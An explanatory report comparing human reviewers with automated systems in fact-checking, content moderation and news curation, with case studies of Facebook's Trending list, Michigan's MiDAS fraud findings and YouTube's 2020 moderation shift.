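The same study also tested delegating the AI's least confident judgments to people. The AI fact-checker answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed with the majority. The researchers kept its judgment when confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of several people on the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The table converts the published accuracies on all 1,918 sentences into numbers of errors.

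| Who decides | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| One person without help, on every sentence | 75.1% | 478 |
| Majority of several people without help, on every sentence | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with unaided people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| AI, with people shown evidence deciding those 280 | 91.3% | 167 |

Handing every sentence to one person would have doubled the AI's errors, while handing over the right 15% to a group reduced them.

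The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing that it worked well on these same sentences. Much of the improvement also came from majority voting. One person with evidence was right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, while a majority was right on 84.5%. With only one person per sentence, the last row would have about 195 errors, so a platform that pays for a single review should expect a smaller gain.

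Practice probably explains part of the gain from evidence, because the people in the last row worked in a later round that was open to earlier participants. By a third round, unaided individuals' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combined accuracy was 90.3% when their majority vote decided the uncertain sentences. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and they were less accurate when shown the AI's full output, including its judgment and confidence, than when they worked alone. Professional moderators are probably closer to these practised participants than to the beginners, so a tool that helps new staff could make experienced staff less accurate.

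### Why good confidence scores are not enough

Nalisnick and colleagues explain why a reviewer often cannot avoid these mistakes even when the software gives accurate probabilities. In their framework, a predictor is calibrated for a particular way of grouping cases if the probability it gives for each group matches the actual rate in that group. Finer groupings reflect more knowledge. A classifier might put all posts containing a certain slur in one group, while a reviewer can separate the hostile posts from those in which people use the word about themselves.

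In some experiments, better-calibrated scores did not improve people's decisions. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that the person may know things the software doesn't. A score of 70% can be correct for flagged posts as a whole but far too high for those the reviewer recognises as jokes. To be useful as advice, the score must also be right separately for the posts the reviewer feels sure about and for those they feel unsure about.

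The paper's own proofs concern delegation and a third arrangement, *combination*, in which the person and the model answer separately and a formula merges their answers. The formula can keep all of the model's information but loses some of the person's, because it receives the person's answer but not how certain they are.

For example, suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of posts in a dialect they speak and 55% in one they barely know, and the formula uses their average of 75% for both. The model gives a post a 40% chance of breaking the rule, and the reviewer calls it a violation. By Bayes' rule, the combined probability is

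(0.75 × 0.4) / (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 67%

With the reviewer's actual accuracy, the probability that the post breaks the rules would be 93% in the familiar dialect and 45% in the other. If wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly keeping one, the formula is wrong to remove the post in the unfamiliar dialect. Asking reviewers how sure they are would help only partly, since people are usually poor at stating their own confidence.

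Delegation avoids this loss because one party makes the whole decision. The difficulty is then in routing each post to the party that will judge it better. If a reviewer's advantage comes from something the system can't observe, such as knowledge of a local dispute, the router can't reliably find the posts where that knowledge matters. The researchers tested their results in simulations and on human labels for images, not on moderation data.

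### Reviewers and models on the same posts

Machine advice tends to help when the person is better at the task than the machine, so it matters how reviewers now compare with models. In the 2025 test by Levi and colleagues, reviewers were more accurate than the models but cost far more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a newer paper from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, scores reviewers and models against labels set by specialists in the platform's rules. Pinterest keeps the absolute scores confidential, so the table shows differences in percentage points from a single trained reviewer. Each cell gives the results for two policy areas. F1 balances precision and recall, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted items flagged as violations.

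| Who labels | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 / +2.8 | −1.9 / −1.3 | +3.4 / +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 / +8.2 | +3.3 / +3.7 | +0.2 / +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 / −7.5 | −2.7 / −0.6 | −3.8 / −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 / −4.1 | −2.7 / +2.1 | −8.8 / −4.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 / −0.4 | −2.7 / +0.6 | −1.8 / −0.6 |

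Three reviewers together had the best F1 in both areas. The best single model roughly matched one reviewer in the first area and beat one in the second. Labelling with models cost about 95% less per item than labelling with reviewers. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested. Pinterest uses the model labels only to estimate how common violations are, not to remove anything.

The F1 scores don't show a difference that would matter for removals. At a prevalence of 1%, Gemini's figures in the first area imply that it would catch 400 more violations per million posts but flag about 32,700 more innocent posts. The real number of extra flags would probably be much lower, because Pinterest deliberately included many borderline cases in its test sets.

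The choice of model and instructions also matters a great deal. A companion paper on adult content, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), found that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one set of instructions, had a false positive rate 47.7 points above a single reviewer's. Engineers refine the instructions by testing them repeatedly against the specialists' labels, which probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Neither Pinterest paper tested reviewers who could see a model's label, so neither shows whether a reviewer and a model together would do better than either alone. But a single reviewer is no longer clearly better than the model, and the meta-analyses give little reason to expect a gain from combining them in that situation.

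### Who decides what is correct

All these scores depend on human labels for the correct answers. The labels came from specialists at Pinterest, from highly rated fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study, and, in the test by Levi and colleagues, from reviewers whose work a senior colleague sampled.

In moderation, "correct" usually means a decision matches the written policy. According to *CoPE* (2025), frontline reviewers mostly have no discretion, and platforms write their policies so that different people will apply them the same way. A reviewer can therefore be marked wrong for leaving up a post that most users consider harmless. When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the same items, so some answers that were correct become incorrect.

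People disagree about cases even when the rules are detailed. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that moderators in the same online community disagree at "modest, but concerning rates". The system it presents predicts which cases will divide the moderators and sends those to a panel.

Simple agreement rates can make the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose two reviewers each call 10% of posts violations and agree on 90% of posts. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which Pinterest uses, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

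κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Pinterest treats a low kappa as a sign that a policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. A high kappa doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may all have misunderstood the rule in the same way.

When reviewers make the same mistakes as the official labels, they can score higher than a model that is more accurate. Suppose the official labels are wrong on 50 of 1,000 posts. A reviewer with similar training is wrong on 80, including 40 of those 50. The reviewer disagrees with the official labels on only 50 posts and scores 95%, although their real accuracy is 92%. A model is wrong on 60 posts, including only 3 of those 50. It disagrees with the labels on 104 posts and scores 89.6%, although its real accuracy is 94%. When reviewers score slightly better than models on a test, experts should therefore re-examine the disagreements without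 knowing who gave which answer.

### When adding a person reduces error

"AI helps our reviewers" and "our reviewers correct the AI" are different claims, and the meta-analyses support the first much better. Whether reviewers reduce the software's errors depends on how good its flags already are. Let *P* be the share of flags that are correct. Reviewers clear a share *r* of the wrong flags and, by mistake, a share *s* of the correct ones. They reduce the total number of errors only if

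(1 − *P*)*r* > *Ps*

The reviewers in the worked example at the start cleared 90% of the wrong flags (*r*) and 5% of the correct ones (*s*). They helped a great deal because only 48% of the classifier's flags were correct. If about 95% of the flags were correct, the number of violations the same reviewers wrongly cleared would equal the number of false removals they prevented. If automation bias led them to clear only half of the wrong flags, the two numbers would be equal at about 91%. Above these levels, reviewers add more errors than they remove, so a more accurate classifier can make their review harmful overall even if they work exactly as before.

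This treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a false removal is ten times as bad as a missed violation, as it might be for a permanent ban, reviewers who clear only half of the wrong flags are still worth having until about 99% of the flags are correct, leaving aside their cost. A firm can measure *r* and *s* by adding posts with known answers to the queue and hiding the software's suggestion from half of the reviewers. If hiding the suggestion raises *r* without a similar rise in *s*, the firm should hide it from everyone.

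## Facebook's Trending list and its return to human editors

In January 2014 Facebook launched Trending, a short list of topics that people were discussing on the site. It was separate from the News Feed, the main stream of posts. Over the next five years the company hired people to check the list, dismissed them, closed the list and then recruited journalists for a new product. Mistakes in curating the list could promote a false story or leave out a true one, but unlike mistakes in moderation, they did not remove anyone's post or account.

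### What the contract editors did

In July 2014 Facebook engaged the consultancy Accenture to hire a review team. Facebook (2016) described the team's work in a letter to Senator John Thune, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Software looked for topics with a sudden, large increase in posts and scanned headlines from news sites. It placed candidate topics in a queue, where a reviewer either accepted each one or set it aside for up to about a day. A second algorithm then chose which accepted topics to show each user. Reviewers therefore decided which topics could appear, but nobody approved the selection each user saw.

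Reviewers set aside about half of the candidates at some point, usually because they did not correspond to a real event. Facebook's standard example was "#lunch", which spikes every day around noon. Reviewers could also correct a topic's label. When a towelette from Malaysia Airlines turned up in Australia, the software proposed "Western Australia" as the topic, and reviewers changed it to the missing flight, MH 370.

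A reviewer wrote a headline and a short description for each accepted topic. According to Osofsky's *Information About Trending Topics* (2016), reviewers had to corroborate the description with reporting from at least three outlets on a list of more than a thousand. They also checked ten major outlets, including the BBC, Fox News and *The New York Times*. A topic that led the coverage at five of the ten became slightly more likely to appear, and one that led at all ten got a larger boost.

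### The accusation of bias

On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published accusations from anonymous former curators. According to LSE's *Facebook may be biased against conservative stories* (2016), they alleged that the team had kept out conservative topics and right-leaning outlets and inserted political stories that had not come up in users' posts.

Facebook investigated itself and told Thune two weeks later that it had found no systematic bias. It had checked more than 600 decisions about the topics named in the press. It had also analysed more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days, classifying topics by the declared politics of the users who posted about them. Facebook said reviewers had accepted liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates. They had accepted Ted Cruz, whom they had supposedly suppressed, as a topic more than 160 times.

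This is fairly good evidence against heavy suppression in the spring of 2016. It is weaker for the earlier period, when some of the accusers had worked there, and Facebook could not reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014. Equal approval rates can also hide bias. Suppose reviewers see 100 conservative topics, 60 of them real news, and 100 liberal topics, 50 of them real news. If they accept 50 of each, the rates are identical, but they have left out at least ten conservative topics that were real news.

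The critics could be right even if no one acted in bad faith. Until July 2015, reviewers could not accept a topic unless the first 12 posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. Facebook conceded that this rule may have blocked or delayed topics that major news organisations had not covered. A story that began on small conservative sites could fail the test whatever the reviewer's politics. The LSE essay also allows for unintentional bias, but adds that conservatives may be more likely to see a liberal slant where there is none.

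Facebook had also played down its reviewers' role by calling the list "lightly curated". The Christian Science Monitor's *Release of Facebook 'trending news' guidelines raises new questions* reported that the team's 28-page guidelines appeared to contradict that description. Users who believed the list simply reflected popularity had no reason to ask who chose the topics or by what rules.

### Two rounds of cuts

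Facebook removed several checks on sources three months before it removed the editors. In the May letter, it promised to stop using both outlet lists, the scan of outside headlines and the boost for widely covered stories. It also promised that reviewers would no longer set a topic aside because its source was "unreliable", because that practice gave them more discretion than the company had intended. These changes responded to the complaint about bias, but made it easier for a false story to get through.

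In the second round, on 26 August 2016, Facebook dismissed the contract editors. Lichterman (2016), writing for Nieman Lab, put the number at 26, while Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* put it at 15 to 18. According to Quartz, they learned at 4pm that they had lost their jobs and had to leave the building by 5pm. Engineers took over the checking.

Facebook gave two reasons for the change in its announcement, *Search FYI*. It wanted to offer Trending to more people and cover more topics, which would be hard if staff summarised each topic by hand. After the bias dispute, it also wanted the team to make fewer individual decisions.

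Facebook said in the same announcement that people would still screen out topics such as "#lunch". Trending was therefore not fully automated after August 2016, although many accounts described it that way. The larger change was to what the remaining staff had to check.

| | Before the May changes | After 26 August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a real event | A reviewer checked | A reviewer still checked |
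| Sources | At least three outlets from a list of more than 1,000 | Three recent articles from any site, or one recent article and five related posts |
| Doubtful source | A possible reason to set the topic aside | No longer a reason |
| Story shown with the topic | A reviewer could reject it as biased, irrelevant or clickbait | Nobody checked the link |
| Description | A reviewer wrote it | Software took an excerpt from an article |

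Within three days, the list was promoting a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologised. According to the Associated Press report *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016), the company said its editors had mistakenly believed the story before realising the error. It also said the story had met the conditions for acceptance because enough articles had covered it. The number of articles shows only how far a story has spread, so a widely reported hoax can meet those conditions too. The people who screened the list could reject a topic, but they were no longer instructed to check whether it was true.

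### What the Washington Post counted

*The Washington Post* then checked whether the Kelly story was an isolated mistake. Its journalists logged every story that trended on four Facebook accounts during the workdays from 31 August to 22 September 2016. *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem* (Ingram, 2016) adds that they recorded the list every hour. The Post's article, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, reports five stories that were indisputably fake and three that were profoundly inaccurate, or about one every two working days. These do not include the Kelly story, which trended before the logging began.

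One of the fake stories, about magical features of a new iPhone, came from a site with "fakingnews" in its address. Another came from SportsPickle, a well-known satirical site. A reviewer who checked the source would probably have caught both. A tabloid story that called the attacks of 11 September 2001 a "controlled demolition" also trended.

The count is probably too low, because Facebook personalised the list and the journalists didn't watch it at night or at weekends. But the Post had no comparable log from the editors' time, and it didn't report how many stories it checked. The audit therefore shows that false stories trended repeatedly after the change, but it doesn't measure how much the change increased their number. The gap in the rules makes a large increase likely.

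Fixing biased selection by editors may not stop an automated process from passing false stories, and the reverse is also true. An outsider could look for bias by re-examining a random sample of rejected topics without seeing who had posted about them, but someone has to check the story itself to catch falsehoods. Facebook responded to its bias problem by reducing all kinds of human judgment, including the judgment of sources, which it still needed.

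Removing editors doesn't guarantee neutral selection either. Ingram (2016), in *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won’t Solve Facebook’s Bias Problem*, recalls that after the police shooting in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, most users saw nothing about it in Trending, but did see posts about the "Ice Bucket" challenge. According to Facebook's letter, the algorithm at the time handled sudden spikes better than topics that stayed at a high volume for a long period, which probably explains the difference. Reviewers added "Ferguson" by hand to compensate. Someone who saw only the addition could easily have taken it for political favouritism.

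### The News Tab

Facebook kept Trending for almost two more years, saying that better algorithms would deal with hoaxes, and closed it in June 2018. By then Trending had reached only five countries and produced less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers, according to Tobitt (2019), in *Facebook hiring ‘small team’ of journalists ahead of US news tab launch*. The wide expansion Facebook had given as a reason for automating the list never happened.

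In August 2019 the company advertised for journalists again, this time for a separate news section of its app. It reportedly planned a team of fewer than ten people. They would choose the stories in a part of the section called Top News, and algorithms would choose most of the rest from signals such as the pages a user followed. The journalists would not write articles or edit headlines.

Facebook changed the terms of employment as well. Abril (2019), in *Facebook Is Hiring Journalists Ahead of a Closely-Watched Return to News*, reports that the new curators would be experienced employees, whereas the company described the Trending team as contractors with limited experience. CJR's *Facebook tries to rewrite the past by hiring journalists again* (2019) notes that some former curators disputed that description. Direct employment made it harder for Facebook to blame a bad choice on a contractor,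 but it did not remove the suspicion of bias, since Facebook also planned to pay selected publishers and critics could ask how it had picked them.

Campbell Brown, who ran Facebook's news partnerships, said the company brought back editors because algorithms need enormous amounts of data and time before they can personalise news well (Nieman Lab, 2019).

The product launched in the United States as Facebook News in October 2019. Meta closed it in Britain, France and Germany in December 2023 and in the United States and Australia in April 2024, saying that few people used it. By then the company was moving away from news in general, so the closure is poor evidence of how well the editors did their job.

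### An editor against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment at a large German news site that supports Brown's point about data. Between December 2017 and May 2018, the site randomly assigned each visit to one of two versions of its homepage. In one, an editor had ordered all the articles. In the other, an algorithm chose the fourth article for each reader and left the top three unchanged. It picked from the roughly 80 articles that editors had already put on the homepage, using the reader's past clicks and what other readers were currently clicking on.

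| Comparison | Clicks on the fourth article, algorithm against editor |
|---|---|
| All visits, simple average | −1.1% |
| Visits by the same reader | about +4% |
| Readers with 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| Six days when a bug cut off new personal data | −11% |

The first two rows differ partly because a comparison within readers excludes people who visited only once, and the algorithm had no data on them. The editor did better with readers who had made up to about three visits, and the algorithm did better from around five.

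The editor also did better on days with surprising news, such as Olympic gold medals or sudden developments in Germany's coalition talks. The algorithm had little past behaviour to learn from on those days, while an editor could judge at once that a story was important. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023) reports that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones.

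The gain for the site was small because the fourth position received only about 3% of all clicks, so 4% more clicks there would add roughly 140,000 to the site's 120 million a month. Claussen and colleagues estimated a gain of 4.5 million by assuming that an algorithm could reorder the whole page equally well, which the experiment did not test. In the published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculated that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. In that combination, a form of deferral, the site uses the editor's choice for new readers and the algorithm's for regular ones.

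Clicks are a limited measure of good curation. The algorithm narrowed the range of subjects that individual readers clicked on, and the effect grew as they returned to the site. The experiment also could not reproduce Trending's worst failure, because the site's own journalists and partners had produced every article the algorithm could choose.

### Editors and software at Apple News

Apple News was a closer comparison to Trending, because its app showed a list chosen by editors above one chosen by an algorithm. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, collected both lists for 62 days in spring 2019. Apple's editors picked five Top Stories at a time from among 100 to 200 suggestions a day. The algorithm's list, Trending Stories, showed up to six stories and changed about every 20 minutes.

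| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the three most common sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Evenness across sources (1 = all equally common) | 0.780 | 0.689 |
| Average time a story stayed up | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

The evenness scores mean the editors' list was roughly as varied as one that drew equally on 33 sources, and the algorithm's list was roughly as varied as one that drew equally on 21. The algorithm's headlines more often featured celebrities and phrases such as "found dead", while the editors' headlines featured health policy, immigration and foreign affairs.

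Whether this makes the editors' list better depends on what the lists were for. A list meant to show popular stories may be working as intended even if it contains a lot of celebrity news. Bandy and Diakopoulos did not check whether the stories were true, so their audit provides no evidence about hoaxes.

It also gives critics of editors some support. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez appeared in 12 headlines on the algorithm's list and in none on the editors' list. An earlier British study that Bandy and Diakopoulos cite found that 75% of 1,031 Top Stories came from six publishers. Editors' choices can also be narrow. Because every user in a country saw the same Top Stories, one small team's habits affected a very large audience.

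### A newspaper front page in 2025

Some newspapers now build editorial judgment into their ranking software. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes the system at Aftenposten, a leading Norwegian newspaper with 700,000 daily online users. For the part of the front page that is the same for everyone, the software gives each article two scores from 0 to 100 and adds them using fixed weights. One score reflects recent clicks, and the other combines publication time with the article's "initial news value", a rating of its importance.

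Suppose a celebrity story scores 90 for clicks and a combined 40 for news value and recency, while a new report on the national budget scores 20 and 95. With equal weights, the celebrity story wins 65 to 57.5. If clicks count for 40% and the combined score for 60%, the budget report wins 65 to 60. Whoever sets the weights makes an editorial decision about thousands of articles at once, and an outsider can examine that decision more easily than thousands of separate choices by editors.

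A formula like this works fairly well for a newspaper because its journalists have already checked the articles the software ranks. Facebook's software drew on anything users posted about, so Trending needed people to judge sources before a topic reached the list, even if an algorithm then set the order.

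## Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. The software made some findings alone, and staff took part in others. The agency later rechecked both kinds. Its review comes closer to a comparison of decisions made with and without people than the Facebook case does, because nobody kept a log that could show how many false stories Facebook's editors had stopped.

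### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a suit by five people whom the agency had accused. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency had supplied, and did not learn from data.

The software compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they received letters. If they missed the deadline, the rules treated them as having intentionally misled the agency. The questionnaire did not warn them of this or give the facts behind the suspicion.

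Claimants who answered were not much safer, because certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing.

The agency created some of the mismatches itself by spreading wages evenly over the weeks of a quarter when it had only the employer's quarterly total. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spreading the wages gives $500 for every week, so the claimant seems to have hidden $500 a week while out of work. The agency found that Khadija Cole, one of the five plaintiffs, had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

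Claimants had 30 days to appeal a finding. The software then issued a demand for repayment with interest and a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, depending on its size. If claimants did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. For Patti Jo Cahoo, the agency put the overpayment at $7,095 and the penalty at $28,380.

Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money. The agency often sent notices to old addresses, or to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided cases dating back to 2007.

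### What the agency found when it checked

| Findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, interim figures (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Staff involved, final review (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure comes from a review that overturned 20,965 findings and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017). The review covered fewer than half of the roughly 53,600 cases known at the time, so the figure is not the error rate of the whole system, although people often quote it that way.

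The 85% and 44% come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The final review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. If it included all the cases from the first review, the agency reversed only about 74% of the computer-only findings it added later. Across both groups, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

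The final review left out 4,955 cases that people had settled through appeals. Michigan's auditor general had found that appeals upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings, according to a letter quoted in The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. Appeals reversed or dismissed 64%. Both figures cover only people who appealed.

Some claimants still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. This account suits the agency, but it is plausible because MiDAS could not assess intent. If it is accurate, MiDAS often identified a real overpayment but wrongly imposed a penalty several times as large.

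The number of people wrongly accused is less certain than the number of cases. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts it at about 40,000. But in early 2017 the agency gave the same figure for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it later upheld. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case.

### Why 85% and 44% are hard to compare

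The error rate was half as high in cases involving staff, but their involvement may not explain the difference. Staff weren't assigned cases at random, and the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger from the start. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), these cases also included contact with the claimant. That contact may have reduced errors regardless of who made the decision, because claimants can correct a mistake only if they see the questionnaire and reply.

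The line between the groups was also unclear because staff could open a case that the software then decided. An employee typed in plaintiff Hyon Pak's old handwritten answers and opened his cases, which the software closed about four hours later. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings about another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log listed them as the software's work, with steps seconds apart, between 8pm and 1am.

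The agency's own counts also changed. *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with Legislature in continuing efforts* (2017) reported about 22,000 cases handled by computer alone and about 28,000 with staff involved. Six months later, the agency's counts were 40,195 and 22,589. The agency must have reclassified some cases or changed which ones it included.

The most serious problem is that the final review counted only cases that ended in a penalty, which left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose both groups began with 850 wrong accusations in every 1,000. If investigators cleared 731 of the 850 and upheld all 150 correct accusations, 119 of the remaining 269 findings would be wrong, or 44%. The investigators would have caught 86% of the errors. But if only 44% of the accusations they received were wrong, they could have cleared nobody and produced the same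 figure.

So the 44% alone can't show how much the investigators helped. Involving a person was still not enough to make a finding reliable, since the agency later withdrew nearly half of the findings in this group.

### The rules and the people who applied them

The court record suggests that much of the human involvement was weak. Staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the software. If a claimant had not answered the questionnaire, the rules required employees to find fraud too. This went beyond automation bias, because the rules left staff little room to reject the software's finding.

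The best evidence about causes is the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gives reasons for the reversals in the first half of the staff-involved group.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| Agency had spread wages over the quarter | 72% |
| Claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% |
| Information arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
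| No overpayment | 5% |
| Hearing system returned the case | 0.5% |

The agency reversed 47.5% of these cases, so wage spreading accounts for about 34 percentage points and everything else for about 13. Some of the people it cleared may have been hiding wages, because it reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Still, wage spreading was a bad rule, and it explains most of the reversals in this group, even though people had handled the cases.

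This suggests that the rules were the main fault. Staff who had to follow them would have made many of the same wrong findings, more slowly. Better rules, such as requiring weekly wage records and not treating silence as guilt, would have helped even without staff. Judging intent would still have required someone to hear the claimant's explanation.

The absence of people still mattered, because staff with some discretion might have resisted the rules. The older system required human judgment, and its staff were reluctant to find fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, treated this reluctance as a fault and recommended changing it.

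CSG proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to overrule the software, so agreeing with it would have been easier. In its call for bids, which CSG helped to write, the agency went further and asked for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

### The end of automatic findings

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that the agency had not acted on his advice. According to a 2021 U.S. District Court opinion in the Cahoo case, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

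She kept defending their legality. In September the U.S. Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, and she replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November.

Trained staff then took over investigating and deciding every fraud case. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency describes how the settlement of an earlier federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, formalized these and other changes. The agency agreed to make reasonable attempts to reach claimants, send findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and wait for any appeal to end before collecting money. These commitments addressed the known causes of error more directly than the return of staff did.

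The state also made human verification a legal requirement. The governor signed the law in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported. That July, the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, and in August it said it was refunding $20.8 million, according to another Associated Press (2017) report.

There is little evidence on how accurate the new fraud findings were. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed, but that figure covers every kind of dispute and only people who appealed. In 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he still got daily calls about MiDAS problems like the earlier ones. One woman said the state was deducting an old debt from her benefits although it had cleared her of fraud. The agency chose a $78 million replacement for its claims system in November 2022, according to its *Audit of unemployment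 claims processing ignores context* (2023).

### Who answered for the findings

Grant Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015. It had demanded $19,910 from him, and he had appealed on time, but the appeal did not stop the state from collecting while he waited. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund before anyone had considered his evidence. The agency later declared its findings void and returned the money.

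The courts then spent years deciding whether Bauserman could sue. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 as filed too late, and the Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights when no other adequate remedy exists. The agency had argued that unemployment law already provided remedies. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim, while the third would have applied a test from a 1987 case and refused damages on these facts. The ruling meant that the state could be liable, but the majority did not decide whether Bauserman's allegations were true.

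The state settled for $20 million, separately from the earlier refunds. The Ford School says the plaintiffs were to receive more than the agency had falsely claimed from them, after waiting nearly nine years.

Suing the people and companies behind MiDAS was harder. The Cahoo plaintiffs sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the last two employees in the case, Moffet-Massey and Geskey. Officials have qualified immunity from damages unless they broke clearly established law. By then the case covered only four individuals, and the court said that each had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything. It found that no earlier case had clearly established that the notices were unconstitutional, but it did not decide whether they were.

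FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG, which also managed the project, said the agency was responsible because it had set the rules. They also argued that automation had not harmed most of the plaintiffs because human examiners had decided their cases. The district court rejected that argument in 2020 because the examiners had applied the same rules and sent the same deficient notices.

In 2021 the court also refused to dismiss the claims against the two companies. FAST said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that no law had banned automatic decisions. The court answered that Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims, and that software was not a representative. FAST had also promised in its contract that its letter templates would meet state and federal requirements. The claims against both companies were still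 pending in June 2023.

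## YouTube and Facebook when reviewers were sent home in 2020

Unlike Michigan's agency, which had planned to let software make fraud findings alone, YouTube and Facebook gave their software more authority in a hurry, after Covid-19 led them to send reviewers home in March 2020. Neither company said how many reviewers it had lost, but both already published regular moderation figures, which allow a rough comparison of the months before, during and after the shortage.

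Both companies expected the change to cause problems. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that automated review of some content might make the company "a little less effective in the near term", Michigan Public (2020) reported. YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some content without human review.

### YouTube's choice between two kinds of error

YouTube's reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to the company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With far fewer reviewers, YouTube had to decide what to do with flagged videos that nobody had time to watch.

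YouTube considered two options. It could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept removals accurate but left more rule-breaking videos online. Or it could let the software remove more videos by itself, knowing that some of them broke no rule. YouTube chose the second option and said it did so because responsibility was its top priority. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to catch as many violations as possible.

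The rule for sending posts to reviewers helps explain how much this choice can affect removals. If no reviewer is available, the software should remove a video when the probability that it breaks a rule is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the loss from a false removal and *b* is the loss from a missed violation. The threshold is 0.5 if the two losses are equal, and 1/11, or about 0.09, if a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false removal.

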